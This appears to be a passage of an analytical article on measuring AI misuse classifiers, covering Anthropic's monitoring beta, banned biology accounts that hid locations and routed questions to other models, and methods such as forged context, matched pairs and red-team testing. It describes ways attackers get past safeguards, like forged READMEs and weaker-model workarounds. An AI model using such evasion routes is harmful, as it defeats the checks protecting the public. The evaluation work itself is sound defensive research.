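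Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the system entered public beta on 23 November 2026. When it detects a suspicious pattern, it opens a "Safety Case" that lists the type of harm and the transcripts involved. The customer's staff read the transcripts and report back to Anthropic, which receives data about the monitoring but can't see the conversations. There seems to be no public figure yet for how often these cases are false alarms.

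Self-review should work well for a bank whose key has been stolen, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It works less well if the customer is misusing the model or makes money from people who are. The network that Anthropic banned in May belonged to a platform that sold AI access to virologists, and it had used a service with no data retention to hide their questions. A company like that would have little reason to report its own customers, so Anthropic still has to choose carefully which companies may review themselves.

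### The banned biology accounts

That platform is one of five biology cases in Anthropic's September report. The company banned accounts in all five without establishing that anyone meant harm.

| Research | What the users concealed | What the biology classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter the chikungunya virus | Their location and the contents of their requests | Blocked the requests |
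| Planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Location and identity | Confined the work to Anthropic's weaker models |
| Grant application on how the smallpox family of viruses evades immunity | Location and identity | Allowed it |
| Collection of venom components, with a stated medical aim | Location | Mostly allowed it |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national programme | Location, and the names of the substances in progress reports | Mostly allowed it |

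All five projects could have led to useful medicine. The classifier allowed the third because the application focused on making a virus weaker, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen what makes it dangerous. Anthropic had designed the classifier mainly to keep beginners from making known weapons, so the classifier largely ignored the novel compounds in the last two projects.

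Anthropic therefore relied heavily on evidence of concealment. In its view, a sophisticated attacker will make each request look like plausible science, and the warning signs appear only when investigators put the requests in context. The signs it found included false locations, anonymous email addresses and a mechanism that sent sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models. In the chikungunya case, the company also counted the researchers' link to a military institute against them.

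Concealment is evidence of malicious intent only to the extent that malicious users are more likely to conceal things than benign ones. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in the regions where these researchers worked, so anyone there has to hide their location to use it, whether they are developing a vaccine or a weapon. A false location therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 among those users. It does prove that they broke Anthropic's access rules, which was the stated reason for the bans in the last two cases. Asking Claude to keep the names of a toxin and a viral protein vague is more suspicious, because nobody needs to do that to get access, though a confidential research programme might require it for ordinary reasons.

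Affiliation is also weak evidence. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable dual-use potential.

Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers and their institutions, partly because identifying them could expose them to harm. It writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Even knowing the researchers' intentions might not have shown whether their work was harmful. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist in such a programme could sincerely describe a peaceful purpose while working on a weapon.

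Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone can't allow the beneficial work and prevent the harmful work, and that the company also needs information about accounts and institutions, retained data, and access restricted to trusted users. The cases support the first part, but they are less useful for judging how well the other measures work, because Anthropic selected them as notable examples and the report gives no count of honest researchers wrongly suspected in similar investigations.

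### Privacy and guilt by association

When a monitoring system wrongly flags a conversation, the user may still get an answer but lose some privacy, often without finding out. Self-assessment collects no extra data, according to Business Today, but Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for investigation. For a doctor discussing a patient or a lawyer preparing a case, this loss of privacy can matter more than a wrongful refusal. Mowshowitz lists the 30-day retention rule among the good reasons not to use Fable 5 for some work.

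Keeping data longer would catch slower attacks, but it would also expose more benign conversations to every reviewer and to anyone who broke into the archive. Letting qualifying customers store their own data reduces that risk for them but doesn't remove it.

Linking accounts can cast suspicion on people who have done nothing suspicious. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian group that was building software for a swarm of attack drones, and eight of the nine had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic had good reason to treat the accounts as one actor, since the group could otherwise have moved the project to another of them. But investigators also link accounts through shared network addresses and resellers, which strangers can have in common.

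Suppose 1,000 accounts use the same proxy service and 20 of them are malicious, while the rate among all accounts is 1 in 10,000. Using the service then has a likelihood ratio of about 200, which makes it a stronger signal than the trigger in the running example. Banning all its users would still remove 49 honest accounts for every malicious one. It would be fairer to use the link to choose which accounts to review, then judge each by what it requested and received. An honest user can reword a request that a classifier misread, but has little control over who else uses the same network or works for the same institute.

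## How to measure what context adds

An operator needs to know how many honest users a signal spares from wrongful refusal and how many attackers it lets through, but few of the studies described so far measure both. The student competition study, for example, contained no malicious prompts, so it could measure wrongful refusals but not missed attacks. An operator can test its own classifier more fully by removing each signal in turn, comparing matched pairs of requests, attaching forged context to harmful requests, and finally letting well-informed testers attack the classifier.

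The test needs benign and malicious requests, each stored with its full context. The benign ones should contain trigger tokens, since almost any classifier can clear an obviously harmless request, such as a cooking question. Confirmed attacks are scarce, so the operator will probably have to collect them over many months and pay testers to write more.

### Removing one signal at a time

The operator trains the classifier with every signal, trains it again without one of them, and compares the two versions' precision. Both versions must catch the same share of attacks, or a difference in thresholds could explain the result. For example, the operator might set each threshold to reach 80% recall, then count the benign requests that each version flags.

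Blanking out the signal in the finished classifier, instead of retraining without it, would give the classifier inputs unlike anything in its training data. Some of the loss in performance would then come from the unfamiliar inputs instead of from the missing information.

Removing one signal at a time undervalues signals that overlap. If two signals carry the same information, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless, even though removing both would make the classifier much worse. The operator should therefore also remove related signals as a group, such as all those that come from the account.

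Anthropic has published a comparison of this kind for its safeguards as a whole. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, Anthropic reports that Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. When Fable's safeguards intervened on a cybersecurity task, the weaker Opus 4.8 completed it. The 5-point gap is a rough estimate of how much less work gets finished under the stricter safeguards, though part of it could be chance. It doesn't measure how many attacks those safeguards prevent.

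### Matched pairs

Removing a signal can show that it helps on average, but not that the classifier uses it correctly. A matched pair of requests tests this more directly. Both requests contain the same trigger, ideally in the same words, and differ only in context that should change the verdict. For example, a request for a working exploit could come once from a verified Red Team account and once from an unverified one. Under Anthropic's rules, the classifier should allow the first and block the second.

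A pair counts as correct only if the classifier judges both requests correctly. A classifier that blocks everything gets half of the individual requests right but none of the pairs. If the two requests in each pair have identical wording, any classifier that ignores context gets the same scores.

The test should also include pairs in which the context changes but the verdict should not. Campbell and colleagues made such pairs by removing authorization claims from students' prompts. A classifier that gives unverified claims no weight would give both versions the same verdict.

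The people who write the pairs can accidentally introduce other differences between the benign and malicious versions. If the malicious versions tend to come from newer accounts, the classifier may be responding to the account's age instead of its verification. The operator can check for this by hiding the signal under test and training a simple classifier on what remains. If that classifier can still tell the two versions apart, something else differs between them. Even flawless pairs can't be used to measure precision, because precision depends on the proportion of malicious requests, which the writers choose.

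### Forged context

In the third step, the operator takes harmful requests that the classifier already catches, adds one kind of benign-looking context to each, and measures how far recall falls. Researchers tested malware detectors similarly by adding harmless code to malicious programs.

The altered request must still be for the same harmful help, so a request for a ransomware recovery plan would not qualify. Someone therefore has to check that an unprotected model's answer to the altered request would be as useful to an attacker as its answer to the original.

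The operator should also add the same context to benign requests. A classifier that has learned to distrust a certain kind of README might lose no recall when testers forge one, but it would block more honest users whose projects really have one.

Some signals, such as a verified account, are too hard for testers to forge. The operator can simulate the forgery by setting the account's status to "verified" in the test data. Suppose recall then falls from 80% to 10%. If only 2% of attackers could steal or buy a verified account, average recall across all attackers would fall only to 78.6%. The test doesn't measure that 2%, so the operator has to estimate it from another source, such as records of stolen accounts.

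The measured loss is a minimum, because an attacker who keeps trying may find better forgeries than the operator did.

### Testers who know the rules

In the last step, the operator tells testers which signals count, gives them feedback on every attempt, and limits their time or number of requests. The results should show how the testers' success rate rises with effort, since a single rate depends on how long they kept trying.

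Anthropic ran a similar automated test on Fable 5.1. The attacker was a language model that could make up to 400 calls, learned which attempts the safeguards blocked, and could go back to an earlier point and try something else. A program checked whether each attack had worked. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. An attacker that also knew which signals mattered might have done better.

A test like this needs a control group. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working exploits for published flaws from Fable 5.1. It never got one from Fable alone, but it succeeded in four sessions with the help of a weaker model. Anthropic expects weaker models to do about as well without Fable's help. The testers could check this by attempting the same tasks with the weaker model alone.

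Failed attacks can only put an upper limit on the risk. The firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that got no useful information on any of 100 harmful queries. If those queries were a random sample of what real attackers ask, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. Attackers with better methods could succeed more often.

### A worked example

All the figures in this table are invented. As in the running example, a service receives a million requests, 100 of them malicious. The classifier can use two signals that a request is benign: a README that describes a teaching project, and a repository with at least a year of recorded work. The operator sets the threshold for each version of the classifier so that it catches 80 of the 100 attacks on ordinary data, and keeps it there while testers forge whatever signals they can.

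| Context the classifier uses | Benign requests flagged | Precision on ordinary data | Attacks caught after forging | Precision after forging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| README and repository history | 500 | 13.8% | 20 | 3.8% |
| Repository history only | 1,500 | 5.1% | 72 | 4.6% |
| README only | 700 | 10.3% | 16 | 2.2% |
| Neither | 4,000 | 2.0% | 80 | 2.0% |

On ordinary data, the README is a better signal than the repository history. Removing the README from the full classifier adds 1,000 false positives, while removing the history adds 200. An operator who stopped after the first step would keep both signals and value the README more.

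Forging reverses that ranking. Testers can write a README in minutes, and the full classifier then catches only 20 attacks, while the version that uses only repository history still catches 72. Adding the README to that version prevents wrongful blocks of 1,000 honest users but lets through 52 more attacks, or one for every 19 users. Using repository history instead of no context prevents wrongful blocks of 2,500 honest users and lets through eight more attacks, or one for every 313 users. An operator who thinks a missed attack does as much harm as 100 wrongful blocks should use the history and ignore the README.

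### Why test sets overstate precision

The table gives precision for a realistic mix of requests, but most published tests contain a much higher share of malicious ones. On a test set of 100 malicious and 100 benign requests, the trigger in the running example would flag 95 malicious requests and one benign request. Its precision would be 99%, compared with 0.94% in use.

An operator can correct for this with three numbers. If b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

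precision = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a precision of 99.73% and a recall of 98.37% for its filter, measured on 369 violations and 238 benign items. The filter wrongly flagged one benign item, a false-positive rate of 0.42%. At a base rate of 1 violation in 10,000 items, the formula gives a precision of 2.3%. That figure is very uncertain because it rests on a single false positive. The true false-positive rate could be as low as 0.01% or as high as 2.3%, which puts precision between 0.4% and 48%.

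When attacks are rare, the benign test set therefore has to be very large. In the running example, an operator would have to see no false positives on about 31,500 benign requests to be 95% confident that at least half of all flags would be correct.

The type of benign request matters as well as the number. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports average false-positive rates of 0.04% and 0.01% for a detector that checks two models' replies. Those figures come from five public collections, which include maths problems, school science questions and simple programming tasks. Few of these requests are likely to contain the words that attackers and defenders share, so the detector could do much worse on a security team's requests.

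The report calls these rates "apparent" because nobody has checked every item in the collections, and some may be unsafe. Mistaking unsafe items for benign ones becomes important when false positives are as rare as attacks. Suppose a classifier catches 95 attacks in the running example and wrongly flags 100 benign requests, a false-positive rate of 0.01%. An operator who assumed all the traffic was benign would count 195 false positives, nearly double the true number.

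Overall accuracy is even less informative than precision on a balanced set. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) explains that a system can miss many real risks and still have high accuracy because it judges harmless records correctly. In the running example, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

### What live traffic can reveal

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on average, less than 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards. This is a refusal rate rather than a false-positive rate, because it counts every flag, right or wrong, as a share of all traffic.

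When attacks are very rare, almost every flagged request is benign, so the two rates are close if a false positive means any flagged request that isn't malicious. They can be far apart under Anthropic's definition, because many benign requests fall within the scope it means to block. Counting by session also hides how often people are interrupted, because a session with one flag counts the same as a session with twenty.

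An average over all traffic is also a poor guide to how the classifier treats any one group of users. In June, an outside tester known as seconds0 gave 120 benign academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43 of them, or 36%. The test was small and covered a single moment. But its result is compatible with a refusal rate below 5% across all traffic, because most users don't ask questions of that kind.

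The refusal rate can also fall without any improvement in the classifier. Honest users who keep getting blocked may stop asking or move to another company's model, and their requests disappear from the count. One way to avoid this is to sample traffic from a less restricted model. Anthropic took cybersecurity-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these defensive sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5.

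#### Finding the misses

Reviewers can estimate precision by reading a random sample of flagged requests, but that sample never includes the attacks a classifier missed. Anthropic's test of how Fable 5.1 handles searches for vulnerabilities has the same gap, because the company drew the examples from traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out. If the probes fail to recognise some kind of search, the test contains no examples of it.

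Attacks are too rare to find by reading a random sample of cleared requests, unless the sample is very large. In the running example, the classifier clears 989,901 benign requests and five malicious ones. Someone who read a random 10,000 of these requests would have about a 5% chance of finding even one attack.

An operator can look for misses among requests that scored just below the threshold, where they are probably more common. It can also have testers send known attacks through the live system and count how many get through. A second detector that makes different mistakes can help find more misses, but not attacks that fool both detectors.

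### Labels depend on the policy

Every figure so far assumes that each request is labelled correctly, but the correct label depends on the rule. Suppose 4,000 of the 9,999 benign requests flagged in the running example come from honest penetration testers who want exploits. If the label depends on malice, precision is 0.94%. Anthropic's policy blocks such work for the general public, so under that rule those 4,000 flags are correct and the same classifier decisions have a precision of 41%.

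Policies also change. Flagging a request to find an obscure flaw in source code was correct under the rules Anthropic published in July, but has been a false positive since September, when Fable 5.1 began to allow such searches.

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether models can follow such differences. Their design turns the matched pair around. They kept the text the same and changed the rule, using three criteria:

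- **Appearance:** the text contains prominent offensive or sensitive language. A mild, joking or quoted word doesn't count unless such words are severe, repeated or dominant.
- **Intention:** the writer favours harm. Quoting, criticising or neutrally reporting harmful views doesn't count.
- **Demonstration:** the text itself contains methods or details that someone could copy. Merely asking for them doesn't count.

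A question about how to kill someone and get away with it is unsafe under the intention criterion. It is safe under the demonstration criterion because it contains no instructions, but Llama 3.1 70B classified it as unsafe under both.

The team tested four models on four existing collections of online text. The table shows the models' accuracy on one of them, ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between people and AI systems. The last column covers only texts that are unsafe under one of the two criteria and safe under the other.

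| Model | Original labels | Appearance | Intention | Demonstration | Both verdicts right when intention and demonstration differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 90% | 69% | 63% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 82% | 55% | 63% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 64% | 68% | 64% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 86% | 62% | 63% | 15% |

Tossing a coin for each verdict would get both right 25% of the time. The models did worse because they often gave the same verdict whichever criterion they were supposed to apply. Scores of 90% or more on the original labels, which mix several kinds of harm, had hidden the problem.

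Accuracy can be misleading when unsafe items are rare. For example, on Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments, Gemini was 92% accurate on intention but caught only 25% of the comments that were unsafe by that criterion.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as harmful themes and step-by-step detail, and used fixed rules to turn the ratings into labels. Five people checked 200 examples, and their majority verdict matched the labels 82% of the time for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration. Pairs of checkers agreed only 71% of the time on intention, so small differences in that column mean little, but errors in the labels could hardly explain results as low as 6%.

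These models are no longer the newest, and the study covers the moderation of online text, not requests for exploits, but its method would transfer easily. An operator could label each test request twice, once for whether it is malicious and once for whether the operator's policy allows it, then check that the classifier's verdicts match the policy label where the two differ.

### How Anthropic retuned Fable's classifiers

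Anthropic changed the Fable classifiers several times in 2026, and its announcements show how hard it is to judge such changes from the published figures.

| Change | Effect on blocks | Evidence about missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| June, cybersecurity, Fable 5 | More benign requests flagged in routine coding and debugging | Over 99% of attempts with one reported technique blocked |
| August, biology, Fable 5 | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content |
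| September, cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session | Top score on a set of harmful examples, and about as robust as Fable 5 against an automated attacker |
| November, both fields, Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 | Described as being as robust as Fable 5.1's safeguards |

The June change followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same but still trained a new classifier to block the technique. The figure of over 99% therefore measures recall only on that technique, not on variations of it. Anthropic acknowledged the extra false positives but gave no number for them.

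Anthropic's announcement does not include a miss rate for biology, so readers can't tell whether any harmful requests got through. Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, which left plenty of room to remove false positives without allowing harmful requests.

Anthropic has also described the 85% drop in two ways. In August it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, and in September to how often the safeguards fired on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose the old classifier had flagged 1,000 requests, 900 of them elementary and benign. Under the August description, 150 flags would remain. Under the September description, between 135 and 235 would remain, because the figure doesn't cover the other 100 requests.

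The September cybersecurity figure reflects at least two changes. Anthropic made the classifier more precise and also began allowing searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which reduces blocks even if the classifier is no better at telling benign requests from malicious ones. The baseline is also unclear. If it was the classifier introduced in June, part of the drop may only have reversed the increase that came with that classifier.

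The evidence about misses is better for the September change than for the earlier ones, because Anthropic reported recall, blocks on defensive work and resistance to attack together. But Fable 5.1 got the highest possible score on the harmful examples, so the test was too easy to show whether one good classifier misses slightly more than another.

The newest figures, for Fable 5.2, come from early testing that Help Net Security describes. The percentages probably were not all measured the same way, since the September figure covers only Claude Code sessions, while the November test also included Anthropic's other apps. If they were, Fable would now block about 84% fewer cybersecurity requests than before September and 91% fewer biology requests than at launch.

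The scope may also have changed again. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the new model's cybersecurity safeguards are similar to those of Opus 5.5, a less capable model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations that do security or biomedical work to apply for Mythos. If the early testing used live traffic, some of the users Fable blocked most often may already have left it.

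#### Better classifier or looser threshold

Anthropic could settle most of this by running the old and new classifiers on the same stored requests, labelled under a single policy. It would raise the old classifier's threshold until it produced 85% fewer fallbacks, then compare the two classifiers' recall. If the new classifier caught more harmful requests, it would be better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. If both caught the same number, Anthropic could have got the same result by raising the old classifier's threshold. Repeating the comparison with labels from the old policy and then the new one would show how much of the drop in fallbacks came from the policy change.

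A quicker check is to read only the requests that the old classifier blocked and the new one allows. In the running example, a retuning that removed 85% of the 10,094 flags would release about 8,580 requests. If ten of those were attacks, reviewers would have to read about 2,200 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one attack.
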